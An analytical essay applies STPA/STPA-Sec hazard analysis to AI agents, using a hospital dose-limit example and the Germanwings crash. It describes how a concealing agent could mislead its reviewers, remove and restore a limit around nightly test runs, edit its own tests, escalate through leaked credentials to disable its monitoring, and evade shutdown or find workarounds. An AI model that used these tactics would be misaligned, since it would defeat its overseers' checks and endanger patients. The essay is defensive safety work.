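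Whether the test results are an independent source depends on who maintains the tests. If a test expects the software to refuse an excessive dose, removing the limit makes that test fail. When a hospital changes a limit for good reasons, someone has to update the test to match, and it would be natural to give that job to the agent. All four agents might then update the test, three of them in good faith or out of routine, and the engineer would see every test pass, which would show only that the tests match the settings.

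The same FRAM analysis contains a slower version of this problem. A coding agent reads the existing code as context for its next task, so each change it makes becomes part of the standard that people use to judge later ones. Over months, any systematic bias in the agent can enter the tests meant to detect it. None of this requires the agent to have a purpose. An analyst who asks who writes each piece of feedback will find the problem in all four scenarios, but it is most dangerous where the writer has a reason to conceal something.

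### Choosing the moment

In Leveson and Thomas's examples of mistimed commands, the timing is relative to the physical process, such as an aircraft's touchdown. An agent that is hiding something may also time its commands according to when people or tests are monitoring it.

Suppose the nightly tests include an excessive dose and the agent can't edit them. If the mistaken agent removes the limit at a random time of day, the limit will be missing for 12 hours on average before the next test run. An agent that waits until just after a run can remove it for nearly 24 hours. If a failed test reopens the ticket, an agent that cares about closed tickets has a reason to restore the limit shortly before each run and remove it again afterwards. The tests would then pass every night, and patients would be unprotected for most of every day.

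This takes more planning than anything in the knowing agent's scenario, and the agent would have to know when the tests run. But it shows how a series of commands can be hazardous as a plan. An analyst working through the usual table would record each removal as unsafe, while restoring the limit, which defeats the tests, would look like a good action in every row.

Delay also lets an honest agent do damage. In the STPA part of *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the company's safety team orders a shutdown too late, after the AI has produced harmful outputs. The listed causes include slow decision procedures and a late warning signal, both on the company's side. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described reviewing their agents' sessions after they end, so a monitor's warning about a change may arrive when the change is already in use.

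The length of that delay is enough to work out the exposure from a mistaken agent, but with a concealing agent the analyst also has to ask whether the agent can see the delay and plan around it. FRAM can't answer this because it assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions. According to the analysis, an agent strategically evading its monitors would break that assumption. STPA doesn't make the same assumption, but, as with the chat-monitoring agent, it doesn't prompt the analyst to ask the question either.

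### The same tendency in every copy

Suppose twenty hospitals use the same agent. The out-of-date record that misled the mistaken agent belongs to one hospital, so the other nineteen are safe from that error. The outsider would have to get a forged ticket into each hospital separately. But the agent learned in training to close tickets at the expense of limits, so it has that habit at all twenty hospitals. It will act on the habit wherever a ward complains about a refused dose and the honest answer is slow.

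Copies of a model can also share a mistake. If the supplier's manual wrongly described the prescribing system, all twenty agents might remove the limit in good faith, and correcting the manual would then fix all twenty at once. If the removals came from a trained habit, no document would fix it, and a rollback would restore the limit in one hospital without making the next removal any less likely.

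One incident is therefore evidence about the other hospitals, though its strength depends on the cause. If a forged ticket led the agent to remove the limit, the first hospital should warn the others to check their logins. If the agent removed it knowingly, the others should check their own settings for missing limits. They can't tell which to do from an incident report that records only "agent removed dose limit, engineer rolled back".

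The same problem can arise inside one hospital if one model makes the changes, reviews them for the engineer and writes the tests. The control structure doesn't show this, because an analyst draws a separate box for each role. Writing the model's name in each box would show it.

Model upgrades add to the difficulty. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a company that replaces its model overnight while its monitors remain tuned to the old one. If the supplier upgrades the agent at all twenty hospitals on the same night, what their engineers learned about the old agent's behavior goes out of date. The new version may behave better, but it will take time to find out.

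### The missing guidance

Security researchers criticised how STPA handles intention well before anyone applied it to AI agents. In *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, Altawairqi and Maarek (2019) object that the method guides the analyst towards accidental causes but not intentional ones. They say STPA-Sec follows the same basic process and doesn't distinguish the intentional scenarios that security analysis depends on. They argue that these scenarios have their own characteristics, including the attacker's intention and capabilities and the attack surface (the points at which someone could get at the system).

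The criticism is slightly too strong. It relies on a 2013 introduction to STPA, and the 2018 handbook's prompts about adversaries would lead most analysts to the forged ticket. But those prompts only cover where someone might interfere. To distinguish the concealing agent from the mistaken one, analysts also need to ask what the agent is trying to achieve, what it is able to do, and how one interference prepares the next.

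Existing tools don't fill the gap either. Mitra and colleagues reviewed the tools that help analysts carry out STPA and found that three deal with device failures but not malicious attacks. Two others cover security but rely on users already knowing the weaknesses. Hallajiyan and colleagues, from the same group, say that no existing tool covers scenarios in which an attacker initiates the causes. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* instead criticizes the method for neglecting matters such as data confidentiality. That would be relevant if the hospital's agent copied patient records, but it has little to do with intention.

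Altawairqi and Maarek propose adding an attack tree to STPA. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps that could achieve it branching below. Some branches are alternatives, and others are steps the attacker has to combine. Their version has three levels: the attacker's intentions, then the parts of the control loop the attacker could tamper with, then the weaknesses in particular components that would allow it. They also add defences to the tree and use a profile of the attacker's skill and motive to keep the analysis focused.

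Altawairqi and Maarek tried the tree on a 2014 attack on a German steel mill, where attackers entered the plant's network with a phishing email and left the operators unable to shut down a blast furnace properly. They started from one intention, to kill people or cause enormous physical damage, and derived three ways to tamper with the control loop: falsify the temperature reading, increase the hot air, or prevent cooling. This shows that the tree can describe a past attack, but it isn't evidence that analysts would have predicted this one. Altawairqi and Maarek call the work unfinished.

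### Describing the agent under the same headings

They had human attackers in mind. Their profiles run from a "script kiddie", who uses other people's tools, to an elite hacker who builds their own, and none of these fits a hospital's configuration agent. The three broader headings transfer much better:

| | Outsider with the forged ticket | Concealing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | To harm patients or extort money, perhaps | To close the ticket and keep it closed |
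| Capability | Can write a convincing request in the pharmacy's name | Can work out what the limit does and what the engineer will accept |
| Points of access | The ticket system, through a stolen login | The settings, the summary and possibly the tests |

The hospital knows its agent's access, capability and intention with very different degrees of confidence. It can read the agent's access from a list of permissions. It can estimate capability by experiment, although a model may perform below its real ability in an evaluation. It can only guess at intention from what the developer says about training and how the agent has behaved. Access is therefore the best place to start.

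The goal at the top of the tree is a ticket that stays closed, which requires that the engineer approve the removal and that nobody undo it. To get approval, the agent needs a summary the engineer will accept. To keep the removal from being undone, it needs the nightly tests to miss the change, either because it can edit them or because it can avoid them. Since the agent needs both branches, the hospital could defeat the plan by blocking either one. The second may be easier to block because the hospital decides who can edit the tests.

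*Attack Modeling for System Security Analysis*, an earlier position paper by Altawairqi and Maarek, suggests a check that suits this case well. The analyst records which weaknesses make others easier to exploit, then confirms that each such dependency appears in at least one attack scenario. In the hospital, permission to edit the tests makes the dose limit easier to remove unnoticed. An analyst who had recorded that dependency, but had only the mistaken agent and the forged ticket as scenarios, would see that neither used it and would have a reason to look for another scenario.

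The attacker profile needs more caution. It is meant to narrow the analysis, but Altawairqi and Maarek warn that it shouldn't stop analysts from considering other attackers. The warning applies more strongly to a trained model. If the analyst decides that the agent's only objective is to close tickets, every scenario in the tree will begin with a ticket. The tree would then omit the scenario in which an agent has learned to keep the number of failed requests low and removes limits that nobody had complained about.

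## How the constraints change

The hospital can protect its dose limits without first finding out its agent's objectives. Inverting the agent's unsafe control action gives the constraint "The agent must not remove a dose limit while the software is in use". This constraint applies equally to the mistaken agent, the forged ticket, the knowing agent and the concealing agent (scenarios A to D), because it doesn't specify why the agent acts. The scenarios differ in what the hospital must do to enforce the constraint.

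Engineers can write an automatic brake's constraints into its code. For a trained model, the closest equivalent is a written instruction, which the model may not follow.

### Five safeguards for the dose limit

Suppose the hospital considers five safeguards:

- The engineer instructs the agent to confirm with the pharmacy that another limit is in force before removing one.
- The agent gets a more accurate process model. It reads the prescribing system's current settings directly, instead of relying on a record that somebody has to update.
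- The ticket system authenticates senders with a code from their own phones, so a stolen password is no longer enough to file a ticket in the pharmacy's name.
- A separate component, the limit service, takes over write access to dose limits. The agent can propose a change, but the service makes it only after a pharmacist enters it there.
- Before a change takes effect, the engineer reads the actual change, copied directly from the software, and the results of tests that the agent can't edit.

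| Would it stop the removal? | A: mistaken | B: forged ticket | C: knowing | D: concealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the agent | Probably | Probably, if the agent contacts the pharmacy itself and doesn't just reply to the ticket | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| More accurate process model | Yes | Perhaps: the agent learns that nothing replaces the limit, but not that the ticket is forged | No, the agent already knew | No, the agent already knew |
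| Authenticated ticket feed | No, the ward's complaint was genuine | Yes | No | No |
| Limit service with sole write access | Yes, unless the pharmacist relies on the same old record | Yes, unless the outsider can also log in there as a pharmacist | Yes | Yes, unless the pharmacist relies on the agent's summary |
| Engineer reads the change and independent tests | Yes, if the tests cover both systems | Partly: the engineer sees the effect but may think the pharmacy wanted it | Yes, if the engineer reads every such change | Yes, if the tests cover both systems |

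The limit service and the engineer's review cover the most scenarios, but both depend on details that are easy to get wrong. The engineer approved the removal in all four scenarios, so a limit service that carried out whatever the engineer approved would still have removed the limit every time. The service helps because it waits for approval from a different person, who has a different source of information.

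The tests need similar care. Once the limit is gone, a test of the dispensing software alone fails whether or not the prescribing system also enforces the limit. An engineer who believed the concealing agent's summary that the limit was a duplicate would expect that failure and might approve the change anyway. A better test sends an excessive prescription through both systems and checks whether a dose comes out.

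The limit service fits Young and Leveson's emphasis on structure over threats because it protects patients whether the agent is wrong or lying, without the hospital having to know which.

### Constraints that need the agent's cooperation

A constraint that depends on the agent's cooperation doesn't count as protection against the knowing agent or the concealing agent. The knowing agent understood what the limit was for and removed it anyway, so the hospital can't assume that another sentence in its instructions would have stopped it. The concealing agent could report that it had asked the pharmacy when it hadn't. STPA analysts assume the worst case, which here is that a controller whose objectives are in doubt ignores its instructions.

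The instruction is still worth writing because it takes almost no effort, would probably stop the mistaken agent, and might make the knowing agent's behaviour rarer. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions too, so the hospital should analyse the system as if there were no instruction.

A safeguard sometimes depends on the agent's cooperation in ways that are easy to miss. The hospital might require the pharmacy's confirmation but let the agent collect it and paste it into the summary. The engineer's approval screen might show the agent's own description of the change. To find these cases, an analyst can ask whether the constraint would still hold if the agent used all its permissions in the most harmful way.

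Safeguards outside the agent are better at stopping an action than at making one happen. The limit service can refuse to remove a limit, but restricting the access of the drone agent at the military base would not make it raise an alert that it has learned to withhold. The base could send the vision model's detections straight to the operator as well as to the agent. That works because the vision model records the unidentified person independently of the agent. If the agent alone could recognise an intruder, no outside safeguard could detect that an alert was due.

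### Enforcement outside the model

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use STPA to derive rules of this kind in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, using three tools that list events, change an event and send an email. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, as the user agreed, but mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. Nobody attacks the agent, and each tool works as it should.

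Their version of STPA begins with the people affected. For each of them, the analyst lists what they value and defines a violation of each value as a loss. For example, a leak of private information is a loss to the user, who values privacy, and a late notice is a loss to the other attendees, who value timely communication. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, decides which losses are worth addressing, and writes requirements. The two requirements for the calendar agent are that its emails must contain only essential event details unless the user authorises more, and that it must promptly tell every attendee about a change.

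A program can't check a requirement phrased like that, so Doshi and colleagues rewrite each one as a specification about data and tool calls. For privacy, information that is private from the recipient must not flow into the email, and anything derived from private information is also private. For notification, an email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

Before each tool call runs, software independent of the agent then applies rules that can block the call, require another call to follow, allow the call without asking the user, or ask the user to confirm. Doshi and colleagues want this "rather than hoping the agent will follow rules". The rules depend on labels that state what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, makes such labels optional, and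 Doshi and colleagues propose making them mandatory. In the hospital, a rule could block any dose-limit change based on untrusted ticket text until a pharmacist confirms it. If the agent wrote the labels, though, the rule would again depend on the agent's cooperation.

They tested the idea on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic and searching for violations. The search covered every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none. Ordinary sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants, were still possible.

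This is good evidence that the rules fit together, and it doesn't depend on an agent's motives, because the search covers sequences regardless of why an agent would choose them. But the search didn't involve a language model. Doshi and colleagues still plan to build the software that would intercept real tool calls and to measure how well it works across other tools and tasks. The result also depends on the labels being correct.

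*ActGov* (2026) places a check of this type between a working agent's model and its tools. The check gives the agent only the tool permissions its task needs, then compares each call with security rules. An isolated language model classifies details such as where a parameter came from, but it doesn't make the overall security judgement.

Checking one call at a time can miss a plan spread over several calls. If the hospital let the agent raise a dose limit by up to 10% per change, ten increases of 10% would leave the limit about 2.6 times as high. According to a survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the monitors that are easiest to deploy give guarantees for only one step or a short run of steps. *Sapien* (2026) tracks an agent's earlier calls so that a rule can cover the whole sequence.

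*Sapien* also generates its rules from the task prompt, so if the hospital's task prompt were a forged ticket, the outsider would help write the rules meant to stop the forgery. The hospital should therefore have a person maintain the rules for dose limits. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found that the published record for leading AI developers describes access controls and sandboxes but doesn't specify who writes the policies they enforce. The developers may have people who do this and not mention them.

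Outside enforcement also has theoretical limits. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) points out that a check may be wrong about whether an action breaks the policy, and that some effects are irreversible. Rolling back the hospital's settings restores the dose limit but can't undo a dose that a patient has already received, so a check on dose limits has to come before the change takes effect.

### Two checks that miss the same things

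The hospital might want both the limit service and the engineer's review, so that one catches what the other misses. How much the second check adds depends on how often both miss the same change. Suppose each check misses a harmful change with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is r. At r = 0 the checks are independent, and at r = 1 they always miss together. Then:

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

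The p² term is the chance that two independent checks both miss. The other term is the chance of a joint miss that correlation adds, which equals the covariance between the checks. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each check's variance is p(1 − p), and multiplying that by the correlation r gives the covariance.

| Correlation r | Both checks miss, for p = 0.1 | The second check misses a change that the first one missed |
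|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At r = 1 the second check catches nothing the first one missed, however carefully somebody does it. Making the checks more independent can help more than making each one better. If training halved both miss rates to 5% but r stayed at 0.5, the chance that both miss would be about 2.6%. If the miss rates stayed at 10% but the checks were independent, it would be 1%.

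In the hospital, r would be high if the engineer and the pharmacist both read the agent's summary, or both used the old record of the prescribing system. Using a second copy of the agent as a reviewer would probably also raise r. The correlation can also grow over time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes how one set of company policies shapes what a coding agent may do, how people review its work and what the monitors flag. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the volume of changes grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each of these changes is reasonable, but they all loosen control.

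The formula also assumes that harmful changes arise without regard to the checks, which is false for the concealing agent. Suppose there are 100 possible cover stories, and the engineer would believe ten of them and the pharmacist ten, with only one in common. The checks are independent, and a story picked at random gets past both 1% of the time. An agent that can work out which story both would believe gets past them every time. Independence still helps, because the agent has to convince two people who know different things, but the risk can be much higher than 1%.

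STPA assigns no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas explain that you can calculate a probability of failure only if failures follow a statistical pattern, and that failures of software and people don't. They mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also doesn't rank its hazards by likelihood, because estimates from public information "would give a false impression of quantitative grounding". The figures of 0.1 and 0.5 here are invented, and a hospital can use the formula to compare two arrangements of checks but not to measure how safe it is.

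### What distrust costs

A new safeguard changes the control structure, so the analyst has to look for unsafe control actions that the safeguard creates. Suppose a patient urgently needs a large, correctly prescribed dose at three in the morning, when no pharmacist is on duty. The limit service then raises the limit too late.

This unsafe control action doesn't match the hospital's only listed hazard, that a patient receives more of a drug than is safe. Leveson and Thomas say such a mismatch may mean the analyst has missed a hazard. The missing hazard here is that a patient doesn't receive a necessary drug in time. Without it, the analysis would lead to ever stricter limits.

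The hospital could let two doctors authorise one dose for one patient, without involving the agent, while the limit stays in force for everyone else. The knowing agent would then have much less reason to remove the limit, because the ward's complaint would no longer stay open for days.

The engineer's time is limited too. If reading a change and its test results properly takes 15 minutes, the batch of forty would take ten hours. An engineer who had to do this every day would soon start skimming. Doshi and colleagues warn that people become habituated to frequent requests for confirmation, and propose reserving such requests for ambiguous or high-stakes actions. The hospital could ask for a full reading only when a change affects how much of a drug the cabinets release.

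Restrictions can also stop an agent from finishing its work. In experiments with tool-using agents, *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found that checks could intercept non-compliant actions in up to 94% of episodes, but that agents often ran out of turns before finding an acceptable alternative. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, which seems to cite the same experiments, reports that agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Agents made up user identifiers that got them past authentication checks, or found another unsafe route after being blocked.

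Such workarounds matter even if the agent has no harmful objective. An agent that can't change a dose limit might change the patient's recorded weight, if the software uses it to calculate the limit. The limit service therefore has to protect everything that determines the maximum dose.

The loss in task success isn't fixed, however. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small programs to check the details of each tool call against the database, and found that this could make agents more successful as well as safer, because the blocked actions would have silently corrupted records and made the task impossible to complete. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which the agent writes a plan, and the system checks it against the rules before the agent uses any tool. If a later action is blocked, the plan guides the agent towards one that is allowed. The paper reports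 1.7 times the average task success of the best alternatives, with no rule violations. These are benchmark results, and an agent that follows every rule can still cause harm if the rules are inadequate. But they suggest that an agent needs a permitted way to finish its task as well as a block on forbidden actions.

The hospital also has to decide what to do when the agent refuses an order. Barrett and colleagues list cases in which a refusal is warranted because the AI understands the system better than its overseers do. In one, the chat-monitoring agent discovers patterns that predict bomb plots better than the terms its overseers chose, and uses them to flag chats. The overseers notice unflagged chats containing their terms and order a correction, which makes them more likely to miss an attack.

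Something similar could happen in the hospital. Suppose the engineer approves a limit of 100 milligrams instead of 10 because of a misplaced decimal point, and the agent declines to apply it. If the hospital treated every refusal as hostile, it would force the change through and perhaps replace the agent with one that never objects. It would lose a useful warning and might harm a patient.

A better constraint lets the agent object without letting it decide. The current limit stays in force while a pharmacist checks the agent's reason against other sources, and if the pharmacist rejects it, the engineer can make the change without the agent. Rollbacks, however, should take effect at once, because a concealing agent could otherwise keep a dangerous setting in place by objecting. Occasionally the agent will be right to object to a rollback because the older limit was wrong, and the hospital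 will then use a bad limit until the pharmacist finishes checking.

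## Whether STPA-Sec needs the concept of a hostile controller

The hospital could protect most of its dose limits without deciding whether its agent was mistaken or lying. Why, then, should an analyst ever include a hostile controller in the analysis, meaning one that knowingly acts against a constraint it is supposed to respect? This definition doesn't require malice or a mind, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would meet it.

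### Whether the source of a disruption matters

Young and Leveson started with the system's structure instead of its attackers because an organisation knows much more about its own system than about its potential attackers, and may never learn why someone caused a loss. It probably also has fewer vulnerabilities than it has attackers. Young and Leveson still wanted analysts to consider intent, but only after understanding the system well enough to tell which attacks could lead to a loss.

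Young later adapted STPA-Sec into Functional Mission Analysis for Cyber. The US Air Force made this the baseline analysis for its Mission Defense Teams, according to the Sustainability Leaders Network's short biography, *William Young*.

The argument is correct for some safeguards. Suppose a check decides whether to let a command u through, given the state of the system s:

allow(u, s)

If the check measures s for itself, it gives the same answer to u whether the sender is confused or hostile. The hospital's limit service comes close to working this way.

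Now suppose that the check can't measure s and has to use a report r from the sender:

allow(u, r)

The source of the command now matters because it supplies one of the check's inputs. A hostile source, like the hospital's concealing agent, will look for whatever report gets its command past the check.

Aviation has a well-documented case of a hostile controller. In March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He didn't respond to the door buzzer, calls from air traffic control or violent blows on the door. The aircraft crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The French air accident investigator, BEA, attributed the crash to the "deliberate and planned action of the copilot" (quoted in Flight Safety Foundation, *FSF Statement on Germanwings Accident Report*, 2016).

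Baum (2015), in *Germanwings Flight 4U9525*, pointed out that a cockpit door built to keep hijackers out also keeps the crew out when a pilot locks himself in. The door worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that the threat would be outside the cockpit. In the terms above, the person inside supplies r, because the door opens when that person agrees.

Letting the crew open the cockpit door from outside would create a different risk. Evans, in *Germanwings Accident 24 March 2015*, lists a 2012 JetBlue flight on which the first officer locked the captain out of the cockpit after he began to behave strangely, then diverted safely to Amarillo. A door that the captain could always open would have been better on the Germanwings flight but worse on the JetBlue one. Schmid, Vollrath and Stanton (2018), in *The System Theoretic Accident Modelling and Process (STAMP)*, extended STPA to pilots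 who become incapacitated or crash deliberately, and they still describe the door's design as a trade-off.

The designers would have seen the problem with the lock if they had listed "the aircraft is under the sole control of someone who will crash it" as a vulnerability. A defender of the argument that a threat's source doesn't matter could therefore say that they had just listed too few vulnerabilities. A thorough analyst could have added this one, but would do so by thinking of the pilot as a source of harm. Postponing the question of sources is fine as long as somebody considers it later.

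The medical safeguards had the same weakness as the door. Two weeks before the crash, a physician diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Doctors also issued several sick notes, not all of which reached Germanwings. BEA concluded that neither the authorities nor the airline could have stopped him from flying that day, because neither he nor anyone else had told them about his condition. The airline relied partly on the pilot to report that he was unfit to fly, which works when a pilot wants to recover, from a broken wrist for example.

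AI developers already make assumptions about the source of harm, whether or not they analyse it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues use public documents to describe a typical developer. Its security is designed to withstand criminals, other non-state attackers, and unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or hostile states. The developer also sometimes gives its own model access to fairly sensitive internal resources. If that model is as capable as a sophisticated insider, the security was not designed to withstand it. An analyst who never asks about sources of harm would have no reason to notice this gap.

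### Whether a controller can be a threat

A controller's job is to keep a process within its constraints, so one that works against those constraints sounds like a contradiction. If the model is a threat, perhaps the analyst should draw it outside the control structure with the other attackers.

But drawing a box as a controller shows only which commands it can issue, not whether it will issue the right ones. Every controller below the top of the diagram is also a controlled process. Carlucci and colleagues draw three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and an AI coding agent. The agent controls the company's code by writing it and running commands. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or shut it down, and the safety team can shut it down or replace its output with a trusted model's. If the agent writes harmful code, it is both a controller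 taking an unsafe control action and a process that the engineer and the safety team have failed to control.

Analysts have already used STPA this way for people who mean harm. Schmid and Stanton (2019), in *A future airliner's reduced-crew*, studied a possible airliner with one pilot on board and a remote co-pilot on the ground. They took two crashes that pilots had caused deliberately, Germanwings 9525 and an earlier Japan Airlines flight, and worked out how each would have gone in the new system. Their control diagrams show the suicidal pilot as a human controller. The Germanwings version runs as follows:

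1. On the previous flight, the pilot briefly sets the autopilot to 100 feet. Monitoring software connects the remote co-pilot, who checks the flight parameters. The pilot reports that everything is under control, and the remote co-pilot asks nothing further.
2. On the next flight, the pilot sets 100 feet again, puts the engines to idle and starts the descent. The software flags suspicious activity and concludes that the pilot is no longer in control.
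3. A protection system disables the pilot's inputs.
4. The remote co-pilot takes over, or another system lands the aircraft automatically.

The analysis handles a hostile controller without any new type of box. It also separates useful constraints from useless ones. For example, Schmid and Stanton's table requires the pilot to report a decline in his medical fitness, which the real co-pilot didn't do. Disabling the pilot's inputs works regardless of what he reports.

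The software's conclusion in the second step is odd, though, because a pilot who deliberately flies an aircraft towards the ground is fully in control of it. Schmid and Stanton class pilot murder-suicide as a special kind of incapacitation, although they analyse it separately and list detecting the pilot's intent as its own step. The software's categories cover a pilot who has lost control, but not one who has control and should not have it.

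In Schmid and Stanton's version, it makes no difference whether the pilot is unconscious or suicidal, because the right response to both is to take the controls away. The difference would matter if the pilot adapted. A suicidal pilot who knew what the software checks for might choose a gentler descent that looks like a normal approach, which an unconscious pilot won't do. They have the pilot do more or less what the real pilot did, even though the safeguards around him are new. That is a reasonable way to start, but it leaves out adaptation, which is the main thing that distinguishes a hostile controller from a faulty one.

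Placing one controller above another in the control structure also guarantees very little unless the higher one can intervene in a way the lower one can't refuse. Air traffic control was above the Germanwings co-pilot in the control structure but could only call him on the radio. On the Japan Airlines flight, two other crew members were in the cockpit when the captain pushed the nose down during the final approach. The first officer tried to pull the controls back, but the aircraft still crashed into Tokyo Bay. Evans notes that a second pilot doesn't always prevent an intentional crash.

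Giving someone that power creates another controller who might misuse it. Schmid and Stanton's remote co-pilot can take control from the pilot in an emergency and, during departures and arrivals, would support four to six aircraft in turn. They treat this person as well-meaning. A hostile remote co-pilot could do more harm than a hostile pilot, and adding a supervisor would not solve the problem because the supervisor could also be hostile.

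One option is to limit what the override can do. A remote co-pilot who could only trigger an automatic landing at a suitable airport would be much less dangerous than one who could fly the aircraft. Similarly, a monitor that can only pause an AI agent is safer to trust than one that can rewrite the agent's work, although pausing at the wrong moment can also cause harm.

### Whether a worst-case controller makes every action unsafe

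An analyst using STPA assumes a worst-case environment, but not that the controller will do the worst thing it can. The objection is that if the analyst also assumed this, every action the model can take would count as unsafe, and the analysis would no longer help anyone decide what to fix.

The third step of STPA, identifying unsafe control actions, stays mostly the same if we assume the agent is hostile. Carlucci and colleagues list 22 unsafe control actions for their three controllers, and only six belong to the agent. The entries don't include the agent's reasons, so "the agent runs commands that exceed its task" applies whether the agent is hostile or confused. Writing the code that an engineer asked for is also still safe in most contexts. The exception is a plan whose steps look harmless but together cause harm, such as one that restores the hospital's dose limit just before each test.

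The objection has force at the fourth step. If the analyst assumes the agent may do anything, they can explain all six of its unsafe actions by saying that it wanted to do them. That explanation is no use, because the only safeguard that follows from it is to remove the agent.

A better assumption is that the agent may do anything within its reach. Let R₀ be everything its permissions allow it to use. Then the analyst expands the set step by step:

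Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {anything a model of ability c could obtain by using Rₙ}

The analyst stops when a step adds nothing new to the set. If the estimate of c is right, even a hostile agent cannot reach anything outside the set.

Suppose a coding agent can edit files and run commands in a sandbox. Someone has left the password for a test server in one of the files, so R₁ includes the test server. That server can change the monitoring settings, so R₂ includes those. The release server requires a physical key that only staff hold, and nothing in R₂ helps the agent get past it. The analyst can conclude that a hostile agent could switch off its own monitoring but couldn't release software. Deleting the password puts both the test server and the monitoring settings out of reach, so the analysis gives different results for a system with the password and one without it.

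An analyst who considers only an agent's permissions will underestimate what it can do. Carlucci and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which documents cases where the model used multi-step exploits to reach the internet, found credentials, and edited the running process of a tool server. They also describe a typical developer whose agents can read the code and documentation of their own safeguards.

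The weak point is c, the model's ability. Tests may understate it, and it can change suddenly when a developer upgrades the model. Carlucci and colleagues treat inadequate safeguards as a separate hazard. Their constraint is that safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times. If the safeguards fall behind, the company must improve them or restrict the model to what they can cover.

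An analyst who is uncertain about c should guess high, but a high enough guess puts everything the agent has any connection to within its reach. The objection is then correct for that system, since every unsafe action is possible and the list no longer sets priorities. The company still learns that software restrictions alone won't hold and that it needs to disconnect some things physically.

A worst-case assumption is also a poor guide to how people should react day to day. An airline pilot whom Schmid and Stanton consulted considered the brief selection of 100 feet abnormal at a cruising altitude of 38,000 feet, but thought even a human pilot would find it hard to judge. Schmid and Stanton count only 17 known cases of pilot murder-suicide with large aircraft in the history of aviation. If the ground took over whenever a pilot entered an unusual altitude, almost every takeover would be a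 mistake.

Their design has two levels of alert. A suspicious entry brings in the remote co-pilot to help, and control of the aircraft passes to the ground only if the crew is judged to have lost it. They also suggest checking how long a dangerous setting lasts. This handles ambiguity well when there is time to wait, as there is when an airliner takes minutes to descend from cruising altitude.

A coding agent may not leave that much time. Carlucci and colleagues report that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes before review. An agent can delete a database much faster than that. A graduated response works for reversible changes, such as an edit to a draft. For other changes, designers have to set the agent's permissions in advance based on the worst-case assumption, because nobody will have time to weigh the evidence.

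### Whether the question belongs in a separate assessment

The last objection is that hazard analysts are the wrong people to study a model's objectives, even if those objectives are dangerous, because other specialists can test models for bad objectives while STPA concentrates on commands and feedback.

Carlucci and colleagues provide good evidence that STPA is useful without a hostile model. They trace the safety team's late shutdown of the agent to slow procedures, delayed warnings, a warning lost among routine data, and automated systems that had picked up the agent's output before the shutdown. None of these causes depends on the model's objectives.

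They reached a related finding with a different method, which looks for gaps in the early description of a system. The public documents they collected say that developers can pause or restrict a model but don't say who has the authority to do so, and an outsider can't check whether anyone has it. The documents do name an officer who can authorise temporary deployment before a full audit.

The appendix to their paper shows what can go missing when nobody asks about the agent's objectives. A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, the researchers had them checked, and a second instance of the language model grouped them into 35 general types. In six of these types, the agent itself causes the trouble or gets in the way of a remedy:

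| Type of scenario | What happens | Where the agent's objective comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Completion bias | The agent keeps writing code after an engineer cancels the task | It has learned to put finishing ahead of stop signals |
| Misread scope | The agent runs commands that go beyond its task | Nowhere: it misunderstood the task |
| Over-trust | The agent writes code containing vulnerabilities or backdoors | Nowhere: a controller became overconfident and stopped checking |
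| Shutdown that needs cooperation | An unresponsive agent puts off its own termination | Not stated |
| Last-moment evasion | The agent detects the shutdown signal and acts before it takes effect | Not stated |
| Workaround | The agent meets a restriction and finds another route | Not stated |

Only completion bias begins with something the agent has learned to pursue. The entry for backdoors is the most surprising, because Carlucci and colleagues include vulnerabilities and backdoors in one unsafe control action and trace it only to over-trust. Over-trust could explain a vulnerability, which a programmer can leave in code by accident, but it's a poor explanation of a backdoor, which someone normally adds on purpose.

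Their list does contain a type in which a controller knows the safe action but doesn't take it because it would be costly. They apply it only to the engineer and the safety team. In their analysis, the agent exceeds its task only because it misread the scope or used information from the wrong context. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wouldn't fit this analysis, since many of them had read the scope correctly.

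This is a small study, and the gap may be partly an accident. A scenario about a deliberate backdoor could have been among the 250 and disappeared in the grouping. Carlucci and colleagues say that using a language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they describe the types as candidates rather than a complete list. But they were aware of the issue, and they rejected the older Hazard and Operability Study partly because it assumes clear design intent "rather than adversarial dynamics". Their warning about FRAM and strategic evasion doesn't extend to STPA, so STPA is the natural place to look for an agent that evades its monitors. But their list barely includes one. Asking "What if the agent knows?" about each of the six unsafe control actions would have taken very little extra work.

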